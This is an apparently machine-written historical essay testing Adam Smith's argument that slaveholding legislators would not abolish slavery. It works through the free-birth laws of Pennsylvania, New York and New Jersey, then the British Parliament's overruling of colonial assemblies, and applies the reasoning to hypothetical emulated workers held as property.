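# Whether abolition required slaveholders to be a minority of those deciding, and what this means for emulated workers

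## The claim that slaveholders who make the laws will not free their slaves

Between about 1780 and 1888, most countries of the Atlantic world abolished slavery by law. The decision fell to an assembly, parliament, congress or crown, and in many countries the people who made it, or the voters who chose them, owned slaves. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, had argued in lectures some years before he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 that such people would hardly ever free their own slaves, and that a self-governing country would therefore hardly ever abolish slavery.

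The record since then allows a test of Smith's claim, and the result also bears on a possible future. Suppose that someone learns to make working software copies of human brains, called emulations, and that the law treats them as property. If most voters own shares in them, for instance through a pension fund, Smith's reasoning suggests that hardly any voters would want to free them.

The *deciding polity* is the person or body that decides whether slavery is legal in a territory. It may be an electorate, a legislature or a single ruler. The *owner share* is the fraction of a group that owns slaves, and it means little unless we know whether the group is free households, voters or lawmakers. A decider's *stake* is the wealth or income that person would lose if slavery ended.

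### Smith's lectures at Glasgow

Smith never published his lectures on law, but two student reports of them survive. One covers the lectures of 1762–3, and the other, dated 1766, probably covers those of 1763–4. Both are in Smith's *Lectures On Jurisprudence* (1982). On 15 February 1763, he told his students that they were wrong to think of slavery as a thing of the past. He said it had disappeared from only a small corner of Europe and remained in Russia, across Asia and Africa, and in most of America.

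In a republic, Smith argued, abolition would "scarcely ever happen", because the people who make the laws there are "persons who have slaves themselves". He expected these lawmakers to keep adding to masters' power over their slaves, since a master's profit rises with that power. He thought fear would lead them to do the same, because in a rich country slaves far outnumber free people, who live in dread of them. He cited a Roman household whose 400 slaves were led off to execution because someone had murdered their master. Rome was also the country that gave its free citizens the most liberty, and Smith thought the two facts were connected, because the freer masters are, the less anyone can restrain them.

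Smith returned to the point thirteen years later, in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, with an example from the sugar colonies. A magistrate who protected a slave interfered with the master's property. In a French colony, where government was largely arbitrary, officials interfered with everybody's property and could interfere with a slaveholder's too. In an English colony, the master might be "a member of the colony assembly, or an elector of such a member", and the magistrate hardly dared. Smith here distinguishes the men who sit in the assembly from the men who vote for them, whereas the lectures treat them as one group.

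### Property and the love of domination

Smith also believed that slavery was bad business, so it seems odd at first that he expected slaveholders to keep it. He said that masters in ancient Italy got a sixth of the produce from very fertile land, while Scottish landlords got a third from free tenants on poor land. Scottish colliers, whom the law bound to their pits, earned half a crown (30 pence) a day when an ordinary day labourer earned six to eight pence. By his account, the mine owners would have saved money by freeing them.

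He gave two reasons. The first is that slaves are too valuable a part of lawmakers' property for them to give up. The second is what he called the love of domination, the pleasure people take in giving orders to those they consider beneath them instead of having to bargain with them.

The property motive is compatible with Smith's view that free labour comes cheaper in the end. The gain from free labour arrives over years, as higher rents or lower wages, while the owner loses the whole price of every slave at once. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, adds that Smith put the profits of West Indian sugar above those of any other crop known in Europe or America. On Garrett's reading, Smith's rule about free labour was advice for a legislator with a long view, and an individual planter who kept his slaves was acting sensibly from his own point of view. According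 to the 1766 report, members of a free government would never pass a law as hurtful to their interest "as they might think" abolition would be. Their votes therefore depend on what they believe about their interest, whether or not they are right.

It is less clear how much weight to give the love of domination. Pack and Dimand (1996), in *Slavery, Adam Smith's Economic Vision and the Invisible Hand*, treat it as the centre of Smith's pessimism and as close to an innate human flaw. Garrett lists it as one of six causes, alongside custom, lack of sympathy and the slaveholders' political power. He argues that on its own it would rarely outweigh self-interest, and that slavery lasts where pride and profit both favour it. The dispute matters in practice because a government can buy out a property interest or wait for it to shrink, but the pleasure of command has no market price. If domination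 were the stronger motive, slaveholders should have refused abolition even on terms that left them no poorer.

### What Smith thought a monarch could do

Summaries of Smith disagree about whether monarchs would free slaves. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* (2019) states that they will not, citing the existence of slaves in Scotland. Garrett takes Smith to mean that a monarch could end entrenched slavery by decree, as could a religious authority with nothing to fear from the slaveholders. *Adam Smith on Slavery* also attributes several passages to the 1766 report that are in the earlier one.

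The Glasgow text supports neither of them fully. In the report of 1762–3, a king offers more hope than an assembly. He loses nothing by abolition, it weakens nobles who might threaten him, and he is "somewhat more of an impartiall judge". He may therefore soften slavery, but he can't end it, because slaves make up the greatest part of his subjects' wealth and the nobles would rise against him before they let him take it. The difficulty comes from the 1766 report, which says there is "a better chance" of abolition under a monarchy. A few lines later, though, it concludes, like the earlier report, that a monarch may gradually soften slavery but will not entirely abolish it, since no one person has the authority to take away so much property at once.

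Serfdom had nevertheless disappeared in western Europe, and Smith's explanation was that kings and clergy had worked together against the landlords. Kings wanted weaker nobles, and royal courts interpreted the serfs' agreements in the serfs' favour until customary holdings became permanent. The clergy had more influence over the poor than over the rich, so they stood to gain if the poor became independent. Smith thought that both king and church had to be strong for this to happen. Serfdom continued in Poland and Bohemia, where kings were elected and therefore weak, and in Russia, where the tsars had great power but the church, in his view, did not have enough. Russia is an awkward case for this part of the theory, because a tsar freed the nobility's serfs in 1861.

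Smith suggested another possible cause, which was that landlords noticed how badly serfs farmed and decided that tenants would pay better. If so, owners agreed to emancipation because they expected to gain from it, which is in tension with his remarks about domination.

The passages on monarchs add a condition that the republican argument leaves out. A decider must want abolition and also be able to enforce it against the people who lose by it. Enforcement never comes up in an assembly full of masters, but it does as soon as the deciders and the owners are different people.

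### The remark about the Quakers

The best-known version of the argument is an aside in *The Wealth of Nations*. Adam Smith had heard that the Quakers of Pennsylvania had resolved to free all their slaves. He wrote that this "may satisfy us that their number cannot be very great", because the Quakers could never have agreed to it if slaves had been a considerable part of their property.

"Their number" refers to the number of slaves, not the number of Quakers who owned them. Smith inferred that slaves were a small share of the Quakers' property, and his inference would hold equally for a meeting in which every member owned one slave and much other property.

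It also rested on a false report. In an appendix to their article, Pack and Dimand trace the story to a letter that Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician, wrote to a friend in Paris in August 1769. A French economic journal printed it, Voltaire and others repeated it, and Smith owned several of these works. The Quakers had not yet passed any such resolution. Their Yearly Meeting urged members to free their slaves in 1774 and required it in September 1776, six months after Smith's book came out.

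Pack and Dimand take their figures from the historians Gary Nash and Jean Soderlund. Seven Philadelphia Quakers freed slaves in 1774 and five did in 1775, when the meeting was only urging it. In 1776, forty-four Quakers freed 80 slaves. Over the next two years, another twenty-eight freed 56 slaves, all minors who had to wait between one and twenty-one years for their freedom. Nine more owners complied by 1780, and eight left the Society rather than free their slaves. A slave was worth £50 to £100, about what many artisans earned in a year.

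Pack and Dimand conclude that Smith was wrong, since the sacrifice was substantial. I would put it at "partly wrong" if a report could have a first person; 

the fairer verdict is that the figures establish a real cost and leave open how large a part of the owners' property it was. The owners of 1776 gave up fewer than two slaves each on average, or something like £90 to £180. That would have hurt an artisan badly and a rich merchant much less.

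A deeper problem is that Smith saw, or thought he saw, an abolition and deduced from it that the stakes must have been small. Anyone who reasons this way about every abolition can never find a counterexample, so a fair test has to measure the stakes separately from the outcome.

### Necessary and sufficient

Smith argued that slaveholders will not abolish slavery if they are the ones deciding. It follows that where a self-governing people has abolished it, slaveholders must have been a minority of the deciders. On this argument, an owner minority is necessary for abolition, but Smith never claimed that it is sufficient, which would mean that slavery ends wherever slaveholders are outnumbered. He remarked that most free people in poor countries own no slaves, and from this he predicted only that masters would be milder.

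A vote for abolition by a polity where most of those deciding were slaveholders would be evidence against the claim that abolition required slaveholders to be a minority. If slavery continued in a polity where they were a minority, that would be evidence that their being a minority was not enough to end it, which would not contradict Smith. Because he wrote "scarcely ever" and "hardly possible", one exception would not refute him, though several would.

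Whether slaveholders are a minority depends on which group is being counted. Suppose a country has 1,000 free households, of which 250 (25%) own slaves. A property qualification limits the vote to 400 households, of which 200 (50%) own slaves. Voters elect slaveholders to 40 of the assembly's 50 seats (80%), because rich men can afford to stand and because the plantation districts have more seats than their population warrants (malapportionment). Slaveholders are then a small minority of the country's free households, but they still run the country.

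Slaveholders can be a smaller share of lawmakers than of the free population when the laws are made elsewhere. For example, they may make up most of the free households in a colony but only a handful of the members of the parliament that rules it.

### A rule for one vote

A simple rule captures most of this. A decider votes for abolition when

conviction + gain > stake.

Conviction is the amount of wealth a person would give up to see slavery end. Gain is whatever abolition would bring that person, such as better rents from free tenants or a payment from the state. The love of domination that Smith describes lowers an owner's conviction and can push it below zero.

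Suppose 100 people decide by simple majority whether to abolish slavery. Slave wealth totals 1,000, nobody gains from abolition, and everyone has the same level of conviction. If 30 of them own equal shares of the wealth, each has a stake of 33.3. The other 70 have no stake, so they vote for abolition if they have any conviction at all. If all 100 own equal shares, each stake is only 10, but everyone has one. They then all vote for abolition if their conviction is 15, but none do if it is 5.

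| Owners among 100 deciders | Stake of each owner | Votes to abolish, conviction 5 | Votes to abolish, conviction 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.3 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Spreading ownership can therefore help or hurt abolition. Going from 30 owners to 100 destroys a safe majority for abolition if conviction is weak, while going from 60 to 100 creates a majority if conviction is fairly strong. Slaves are worst placed when exactly half of the deciders are owners, because the non-owners can no longer win alone and each owner has 20 to lose. Any conviction is enough when fewer than half are owners, and the conviction required falls from 20 towards 10 as ownership spreads beyond half.

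Under this rule, the necessity claim fails when owners care more about ending slavery than about their stake, or expect to gain from ending it. The sufficiency claim fails when non-owners have no positive conviction, perhaps because they hope to own slaves themselves or fear competition from freed workers. The example also leaves out effort. An owner with 33 at risk will spend money and time to keep it, while a non-owner with a conviction of 0.1 may not turn up.

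### Emulated workers

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. It would reproduce the activity of the brain's cells and connections, which is a stricter standard than imitating the person's behaviour. Whoever held the file could run many copies at once.

No human emulation existed as of October 2026, and none is close. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says emulation requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling the result on a computer. According to its summary, nobody had yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons in any animal, though researchers were gathering enough data to attempt fruit flies and larval zebrafish. The announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), describes such recordings as "already feasible" in animals with under a million neurons, and adds that wiring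 maps are growing faster than the ability to record activity across them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and heading towards $1 by 2030. But a human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

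If emulations arrive and can do paid work, as the economist Robin Hanson has imagined, the law will have to settle whether they belong to themselves or to whoever holds the file. At first humans would make that decision, and some of them would be owners, as in Smith's republic. Ownership would probably be less direct, though. Smith's Roman kept his slaves in his house and on his land, whereas a company could run millions of emulations, and nearly every voter could own shares in it through a pension. That would put the electorate in the bottom row of the table, where everyone has a stake but the stakes are small. Any *human constituency* for the emulations, meaning humans with political power and a reason to support their freedom, would have to come from people whose convictions mattered more to them than their shares.

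## How Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey outvoted their slaveholders

At the time of the American Revolution, fewer than a tenth of the half million slaves in the thirteen colonies lived in the North. The economic historian Jenny Bourne puts the number at just over 20,000 in New York, the most of any northern state, and close to 12,000 in New Jersey. Most free families in these states owned no slaves, and each state's legislature could decide for itself whether to abolish slavery. Abolition under these conditions is consistent with Smith's argument. Pennsylvania's legislature voted for it in 1780, New York's in 1799 and New Jersey's in 1804.

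None of these acts freed a living slave. Each was a *free-birth law*, which frees the children born to enslaved mothers after a set date, usually after years of service, and leaves everyone already enslaved where they were. (Brazil passed one too, in 1871.)

### Pennsylvania, 1780

Pennsylvania's assembly passed its abolition act on 1 March 1780 by 34 votes to 21. The Bureau of the Census' *A Century of Population Growth* (1909) reports that 2.5% of the state's families owned slaves at the first federal census in 1790, and that these families owned two on average. Slaves made up 0.9% of the population. The share of families owning slaves was presumably higher in 1780, but it would have had to be twenty times the 1790 figure to reach half. Smith's guess that Pennsylvania's Quakers owned few slaves also fits the state as a whole.

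Twenty-one votes against abolition looks like a lot given how few slaveholders there were. The most consistent opponents were German Lutheran and Reformed members from heavily German counties. At least three-quarters of them voted no, according to the Pennsylvania Historical & Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, while Episcopalians and Presbyterians split.

The Germans had the least to lose. The Bureau of the Census sorted the white families of 1790 by surname and found slaves in 204 of 19,307 German families (1.1%), compared with 2.6% of English and Welsh families and 5.0% of Scottish ones. Surnames are a crude guide, and assemblymen may have owned more slaves than their voters did. Still, property can't explain much of this opposition. The Pennsylvania Historical & Museum Commission suggests that the Germans feared for their social status once slaves were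 free. Under the rule for one vote, they had almost no stake but expected a negative gain.

The terms also moved in the owners' favour before the vote. George Bryan, the politician behind the measure, had first proposed to free the children at 18 for girls and 21 for boys, according to Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780*. The act kept both in service until 28. Even so, residents of Lancaster and Chester counties petitioned against it.

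### What a free-birth law cost an owner

Benton, in *Slavery and the New York State Legislature*, reprints the main clauses of New York's act of 1799. It worked like this:

1. A woman who was a slave on 4 July 1799 remained one, and so did any children she already had.
2. A child she bore after that date was free in law, but had to work for her owner until the age of 28 if male or 25 if female.
3. Within a year of the birth, the owner could give up the right to the child's service. The child then became a pauper of the town, and the overseers of the poor bound the child out to someone else.
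4. The first women therefore left service in 1824, and the first men in 1827.

The owner lost only the child's working life after 25 or 28, and in 1799 those years were a long way off. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, valued the loss using Maryland slave prices and a discount rate of 10%, which was roughly what owners earned on slaves. If P₀ is the price of a newborn who will be a slave for life, and P_T is the price of a slave aged T, then the right to a child's service until age T is worth

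P₀ − P_T / 1.1^T.

At 10%, a dollar due in 28 years is worth 7 cents today, and a dollar due in 25 years is worth 9 cents.

Suppose an owner has a man and a woman worth $300 each. (The prices are invented, but two or three slaves was the average holding in these states.) The woman's price already includes what a buyer would pay for her future children. Immediate abolition costs this owner $600. Under New York's act he keeps both adults for life. Suppose the woman has a son and a daughter just after the act takes effect, and each would have been worth $300 when their service ends. Losing the son at 28 costs the owner $20.80 in present value, and losing the daughter at 25 costs $27.70. The act therefore costs him $48.50 instead of $600, and he keeps 92% of what he had.

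| | Pennsylvania | New York | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the act | 1780 | 1799 | 1804 |
| Slaves as a share of population, 1790 | 0.9% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Owner share of families, 1790 | 2.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| Slaves per owning family, 1790 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| End of service, men / women | 28 / 28 | 28 / 25 | 25 / 21 |
| Owner's loss in the example | $41.60 | $48.50 | $68.20 |

(The census schedules for New Jersey are lost, so its owner share is less certain than the others.)

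Bryan's original terms would have cost the same owner $94.50. Raising the age to 28 cut the loss by more than half, and the children covered the difference with their labour. Goldin cites the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who found that enslaved girls began to earn more than they cost to keep at seven and a half, and boys at eight and a half. A girl who served until 25 therefore gave her mother's owner more than seventeen profitable years, and a boy who served until 28 gave more than nineteen.

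The right to abandon a child also limited the owner's loss. If a child's service would be worth less than the child's upkeep, the owner could hand the infant to the town and lose no more than the price of a newborn. Goldin credits Engerman with the idea that this explains the ages at which service ended under the New York and New Jersey laws. With a lower age, owners would have abandoned more infants, and with a higher one, children would have served longer than was needed to make owners keep them. An age at which a newborn's future service was worth almost exactly nothing after subtracting upkeep avoided both problems.

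### New York, from 1785 to 1799

New York's slaveholders were a larger minority than Pennsylvania's, at about one in seven households, and they were unevenly spread. In 1790 slaves lived with 2,537 of the state's 8,494 Dutch families (30%), but with only 11% of its English and Welsh families. On Long Island, a majority of households in Kings County (now Brooklyn) reported slaves (61.1%), compared with 34.6% in Queens and 17.1% in Suffolk, according to Newsday's *Long Island in 1790*.

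New York's legislature first took up gradual abolition in 1785, just after Quakers and other reformers founded the New York Manumission Society to lobby for it. *Chapter 13* (2007) identifies the opponents as the members for Kings, Richmond and Ulster counties, where slaveholding was common. These members could not have defeated the bill alone. A commonly repeated claim is that every legislator but one voted at some stage for some form of gradual emancipation.

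The bill failed because its supporters disagreed about what freed people would be allowed to do, above all whether the men could vote. The Assembly and the Senate quarrelled over this. The Council of Revision, which held the state's veto, then rejected a version that denied freed men the vote, and the bill's supporters could not override the veto. One opponent of abolition also used voting rights in his argument, in a letter of 4 April 1785 reprinted as the New-York Packet's *Anti-Abolition Sentiments* (2020). He conceded that all men are born free. But he wrote that the state had recently denied some citizens a vote "to preserve the liberty of the state", and that it was better for an individual to suffer than for the whole community.

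The rule for one vote assumes a simple choice between slavery and abolition, which New York's legislators never had. Some would free slaves only if freed men could not vote, while others refused to create a class of free men who could not vote. Because these two groups disagreed, the slaveholding counties needed only enough seats to decide votes between them.

The law that did pass in 1785 made it cheaper for owners to free slaves voluntarily. Before then, an owner had to post a £200 bond in case the freed person ever needed poor relief. The new law waived the bond if the slave was between 21 and 50 and the overseers of the poor certified that he or she could earn a living (*Transition to Freedom*, 2007).

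The legislature debated gradual abolition again in 1796, 1797 and 1798 and passed it in 1799. Several things had changed by then, but not the views of Dutch New Yorkers, who campaigned against it throughout, according to *Chapter 13*.

One was the distribution of seats. Settlers were filling the north and west of the state, where few people owned slaves, and the legislature created new counties and seats for them. According to Benton's lists of Senate districts, the Southern District, which included Kings, Queens and Richmond, had 9 of 24 seats in 1790 (38%) and 9 of 43 in 1800 (21%). The Eastern and Western Districts went from 9 seats between them to 22, just over half the chamber, although redrawn boundaries complicate the comparison. Over the same decade the number of slaves in the state fell slightly, from 21,324 to 20,343.

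The terms had also changed. The New York State Archives' *An Act for the gradual abolition of slavery* describes the law as modelled on Pennsylvania's and meant to appease slaveholders by delaying their loss of labour. The law also left voting rights alone, so legislators did not first have to settle their 1785 dispute over them.

Benton also counted the slaveholders in the Senate, and his figures are hard to reconcile with Smith's account. Slaveholders held 17 of the 24 seats in 1790 (71%) and still held 23 of the 43 (53%) in 1800, a year after the Senate voted for abolition. About 14% of families owned slaves in 1790, though the share was probably higher among people who could vote for senators, since they needed land worth £100. If the Senate of 1799 had the same makeup as that of 1800, only 20 members owned no slaves, and a majority of the full house was 22. At least two slaveholders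 must then have voted for the act, unless some were absent.

This one chamber suggests how slaveholders could come to vote for abolition, though it doesn't refute him. A senator with two slaves was being asked to give up something like $48, in present money, out of $600. He also answered to voters who mostly owned no slaves. DeWitt Clinton, a later governor from a slaveholding family, took some care to limit his own losses. In 1799 he freed a man named Jack but delayed the release for six years, and in 1805 he applied for reimbursement under the abandonment rules, according to NESRI's *New York Abolition*.

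The historian David Gellman told Newsday that no one seriously proposed immediate abolition in New York, because slaves made up a sizeable share of the population in too many counties. Owners also resisted a faster timetable. The Assembly passed bills to speed things up in 1815 and 1816, but the Senate let both die, the second in a committee led by Lucas Elmendorf, who came from a slaveholding family. In 1817 the legislature finally agreed to free everyone born before 4 July 1799, but not until 4 July 1827, which gave owners ten years' notice.

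That act took more from each owner than the first one did. With ten years' notice and a 10% discount rate, an owner whose slave would have earned the same amount every year for thirty years kept about 65% of the slave's value. But by then owners had much less slave property left to defend. The 1820 census counted only 10,088 slaves.

Owners had freed many of the others. *Transition to Freedom* estimates that owners privately freed more than 85% of the slaves in the state's six southern counties between 1785 and 1827. Many agreed to free a slave only after some further years of good behaviour, which got them reliable work in the meantime, so not all of this was generosity. Nicholas Luquer, for example, promised John Richard his freedom after four years, with two extra days of service for every day Richard was absent without leave.

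Other slaves left the state against their will. New York had banned the export of slaves in 1788, but smuggling an able-bodied slave south brought a profit of £40 after costs, according to the historian Edgar McManus, whom Goldin cites. Assuming natural growth of 20% a decade, Goldin calculates that about 19,200 slaves went missing from the census between 1800 and 1820 because owners had freed, abandoned or smuggled them. Her figure is too high if the census takers left out children born free under the act. An owner willing to break the law could avoid even the small loss that the act imposed.

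### New Jersey, 1804

New Jersey had about the same share of slaves in its population as New York and a slightly larger share of slaveholding families, and it took five years longer to pass abolition. Quakers from the western part of the state backed abolition bills in 1790, 1792 and 1794. According to Montclair State University, all of them failed against fierce opposition from legislators representing slaveholding counties such as Bergen, Somerset and Monmouth. Bergen alone held about 2,300 of the state's 11,400 slaves, according to Tessa Payer of the Wayne Museum.

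The failed bills would have kept children in service until 28. The act that passed in February 1804 released men at 25 and women at 21, according to The Free Womb Project's *New Jersey, 1804*. In the example above, this raises the owner's loss from $41.60 to $68.20. New Jersey therefore passed an abolition that cost owners more than the version it had rejected three times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abolition passed as soon as the price was low enough.

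The act did offer owners something in return. Under the text in Rutgers' *An act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, if an owner abandoned a child, the state would pay up to three dollars a month for the child's keep. If the owner got the child back from the overseers, taxpayers would have paid for the child's keep in the years before the child could earn anything.

Twenty years later the law had made little visible difference. In 1824 a traveller named Peter Chandler crossed into Pennsylvania and wrote that he had left "the land of slavery, New Jersey". His description was reasonable, because even the oldest girls born under the act would not finish their service until July 1825. The historian James Gigantino, whom Montclair State University cites, calls these children "slaves for a term". Slavery did not legally end in New Jersey until January 1866.

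### Numbers, stakes or conviction

The states with larger shares of slaveholders acted later. Pennsylvania had by far the smallest share and acted first, while New York and New Jersey had five or six times that share and acted about twenty years later. Opposition within New York also fits this pattern. Kings County had the densest slaveholding on Long Island, and its members were among the opponents of the 1785 abolition bill. But a small share of slaveholders was not enough to bring abolition. In New Jersey, five families in six owned no slaves, and the legislature still voted abolition down three times.

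Members for Pennsylvania's German counties voted against abolition, as the members for Kings County, New York, did, even though they had almost no slave property at risk. The number of slaveholders therefore isn't enough to explain the votes. Non-owners also had reasons to oppose abolition, and the dispute over voting rights in New York suggests that many supporters backed it only on certain conditions.

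It's harder to separate the effect of small stakes from that of conviction. If most non-owners had felt strongly about slavery, they had the numbers to free everyone at once and leave owners with nothing for their slaves. The laws they passed instead left a typical owner with around nine-tenths of his slaves' value. Perhaps their conviction was real but weak, enough to pass a law that cost their neighbours little. Or perhaps they would have gone further if slaveholders in the legislature hadn't stopped them, and there is some support for this in the New York Senate's blocking of faster timetables in 1815 and 1816. Both probably played a part. Either way, owners received years of other people's work in return for their consent.

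The households of Kings County would very likely have kept slavery in 1799 if the decision had been theirs alone. They lost the right to hold new slaves because New York decided as a state, and they were a small part of it.

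## How the British Parliament overruled slaveholders in the colonies

Slaveholders in the British Caribbean were outnumbered in the same way as those in Kings County, but the older sugar islands had their own elected assemblies. None of these assemblies abolished slavery until Parliament had resolved to end it.

### Assemblies in the islands, Parliament in London

In Jamaica and Barbados, free men with property elected the assembly, and they filled it with slaveholders because they had few other people to choose from. According to History in Focus, the islands never attracted extensive white settlement because sugar estates covered much of the fertile land and tropical disease was a constant danger. Slaveholding also extended well beyond the big planters. Dumas (2012), in *Defending the Slave Trade and Slavery in Britain*, notes that a colony could have many more slaveholders than landowners,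 and that most of those without a plantation held fewer than fifty slaves. Smith had assemblies like these in mind in his example of the timid colonial magistrate.

Parliament answered to British voters, very few of whom owned slaves. It had authority over the colonies but was reluctant to intervene within them. Dumas attributes this partly to the legacy of the American Revolution and partly to a belief that Parliament could change little in the colonies unless the planters cooperated. In Smith's account, kings had much the same difficulty with their nobles.

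The slave trade was easier to stop than slavery because it depended on ships. In 1807, Parliament banned the import of slaves into the West Indies, forbade Britons to take part in the trade and closed British ports to foreign slavers. The act did not free the people already enslaved in the islands, who numbered more than 700,000 when it came into force (Taylor 2020, *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*).

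In May 1823, the abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the Commons to abolish slavery gradually. George Canning, the foreign secretary and leader of the House, got members to pass milder resolutions instead. Members agreed that slavery should end one day, but relied on the colonies to improve the treatment of slaves in the meantime, for example by limiting flogging. Taylor calls the resolutions meaningless. Trinidad had no elected assembly, so the government could impose reforms there by decree. It did so in 1824, but used only measures that West Indian planters had drafted.

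Jamaica, Barbados and the other colonies with assemblies had to pass the reforms themselves. Buxton returned to the Commons in April 1831 with a resolution, printed in Hansard, declaring that in eight years the assemblies had not taken measures to carry out the House's wishes. Buxton was an abolitionist trying to win a vote, and his resolution probably leaves out some small changes. But the assemblies had not brought slavery any closer to its end.

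The assemblies and Parliament were therefore considering the same proposals about the same slaves and owners at the same time, but they reached opposite conclusions. This is about as close to a controlled test of Smith's claim as history is likely to offer, and it supports the claim. We can't tell from this comparison whether the number of owners or the size of their stakes mattered more, because Jamaican assemblymen were more likely than MPs to own slaves and were also likely to have much more of their wealth in them.

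### Counting the West India interest

The *West India interest* consisted of the planters, merchants and creditors with money in the Caribbean colonies, along with their allies in Parliament. It had a formal lobby from 1783, the London West India Committee. Osborne (2014), in *Power and Persuasion*, describes its three elements as absentee planters, merchants who traded with the islands, and agents whom the colonial assemblies appointed to speak for them in London. By 1833 most owners of British West Indian sugar estates lived in London. (Some British widows, annuitants and creditors had money in slaves too.)

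The number of these people in the Commons depends on who counts as a West Indian. The historian B. W. Higman, whose figures Dumas reports, counted members who had a personal or business stake in the islands and sat between 1807 and 1833. He found at least 22 West Indians, and at least 49 planters and 20 merchants who had never been to the islands. That makes at least 91 members over 26 years, with many fewer sitting at any one time.

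| Parliament | Members in the West India interest | Share of the Commons | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796–1807 | 20–36 | 3–6% | Estimates in Kaufmann and Pape |
| Mid-1820s | 35–56 | 5–9% | Estimates in Kaufmann and Pape |
| 1830–31 | 30–35 | about 5% | Higman |
| 1833 | 19 | 3% | Christer Petley |

The ranges for the earlier periods come from Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), which estimates the interest's hard-core support. The paper puts that support at 12 to 19 in 1833, so Petley's figure is at the top of its range.

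Another historian, Nicholas Draper, thinks Higman's count for 1830–31 is much too low and that the true number was nearer 80. Draper includes anyone with a recognisable link to the slave economy, whereas the lower figures are closer to a count of members whose money came mainly from it. Draper's broader definition more than doubles the size of the interest, but even 80 members would have been only 12% of the House.

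They did not vote as a bloc either. Planters quarrelled with merchants, and owners in the long-settled colonies with owners in those Britain had conquered more recently. Dumas says they often split evenly on colonial questions and disagreed even about emancipation. Lord Chandos, a former chairman of the West India Committee, voted with the abolitionists throughout the divisions of June and July 1833.

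### Bought seats, the Reform Act and pledges

The 30 to 35 West Indian members held about one in twenty seats in the Commons, but far fewer than one in twenty voters were slaveholders. The West India interest had these extra seats because constituencies were malapportioned and seats were for sale.

Before 1832, the Commons had 658 members, 402 of them for English boroughs. Each borough had its own rules about who could vote. Some had hundreds of voters, while others had only a handful, and a local patron could usually dictate how those few voted. A man with a Caribbean fortune and no local connections could pay for one of these small boroughs, as men who had made their money in India also did. *Mapping the State* quotes a 1783 defence of the practice by Francis Bassett, the member for Penryn, who argued that people associated with "the interests of Jamaica or Bengal" needed small boroughs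 because they had lived abroad too long to win a seat any other way.

His argument was less strange than it sounds now. The colonies elected nobody to Parliament, but defenders of the old system held that its various kinds of seats represented every important interest in the country. Robert Inglis, opposing reform in 1831, listed the West Indies, but not the slaves, among the interests he said the Commons already represented perfectly well. In effect, the system gave the owners of Jamaica's slaves a voice in Parliament on the grounds that Jamaica needed representation.

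The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 of the smallest boroughs and took one member away from 30 more. It gave most of these seats to the counties and to growing towns such as Manchester. It also let more men vote, although Kaufmann and Pape note that only about one man in seven could vote even then. Taylor says the West India interest lost dozens of allies when the small boroughs lost their seats.

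The Reform Act of 1832 also gave the vote to many Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England and supplied most of the abolition movement's members and money. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the three largest Dissenting groups made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but that Dissenters were 21% of the electorate after 1832, because so many were among the artisans, farmers and middle-class townspeople the Act had enfranchised. The Act therefore removed one form of overrepresentation and accidentally created another that favoured abolition.

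The Agency Committee made good use of this. George Stephen and other abolitionists had founded it in 1831 because the older leaders seemed too cautious. Before the election of December 1832, it asked candidates to pledge themselves to immediate emancipation, and it published lists of those it found acceptable and unacceptable. A pledge gave a candidate with weak convictions a second reason to vote for abolition, since he might lose his seat if he broke his word. William Gladstone, a planter's son who entered the Commons at this election, wrote in his diary about one abolitionist member who seemed to think about slavery only as it affected elections.

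Taylor says that hundreds of candidates took the pledge. Dumas reports that more than 100 of them were elected, compared with 19 West Indians. A majority of the House was 330 members, so if Taylor is right that this was the first Commons with a majority for abolishing slavery, a large part of that majority may have been members who had not taken the pledge.

### Petitions

Most people who opposed slavery had no vote and could only petition. In 1788, abolitionist committees sent Parliament 102 petitions against the slave trade, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to slightly under 20% of adult men by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate. People remarked at the time that more Britons had signed the petitions than had voted for that Parliament.

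On 14 May 1833 alone, the Commons received about 500 petitions against slavery, nearly as many as in the whole campaign of 1791–92. Most of the 1833 petitions came from Dissenting congregations, especially Methodist ones, and from towns in England and Wales. By Higman's count, the West India interest presented only 43 petitions from 1807 to 1833, 15 of them from the colonies.

### Why so small a minority held out for so long

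Slaveholders were a tiny minority of British voters throughout, so Smith's argument gave no reason to expect Parliament to delay abolition. But the slave trade survived for nineteen years after the petitions of 1788, and slavery for forty-five. Britain met the necessary condition long before it acted, so something else must account for the delay.

The number of seats held by the West India interest explains little of why Parliament overruled colonial slaveholders. The interest had 20 to 36 members before 1807, enough to decide only close votes, and it was probably larger in the mid-1820s than when Parliament abolished the slave trade. Its fall from about 35 members to 19 after the Reform Act would have changed the margin of a vote by at most 32, even if abolitionists had won every lost seat.

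Its allies mattered much more. Taylor lists Canning, the home secretary Robert Peel, the trade minister William Huskisson and the under-secretary for the colonies among those who protected it between 1823 and 1830. William Holmes, the government's chief whip, was also the paid agent for Demerara, a sugar colony in South America. Most of these allies owned no plantations. Kaufmann and Pape think that conservatives sided with the planters out of class feeling, respect for private property and concern for the empire. These concerns outweighed any conviction they had against slavery.

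The planters worked hard to keep such people on their side. Dumas describes a London society of planters and merchants that paid for its lobbying with a levy on West Indian imports and recorded 280 meetings between 1785 and 1807.

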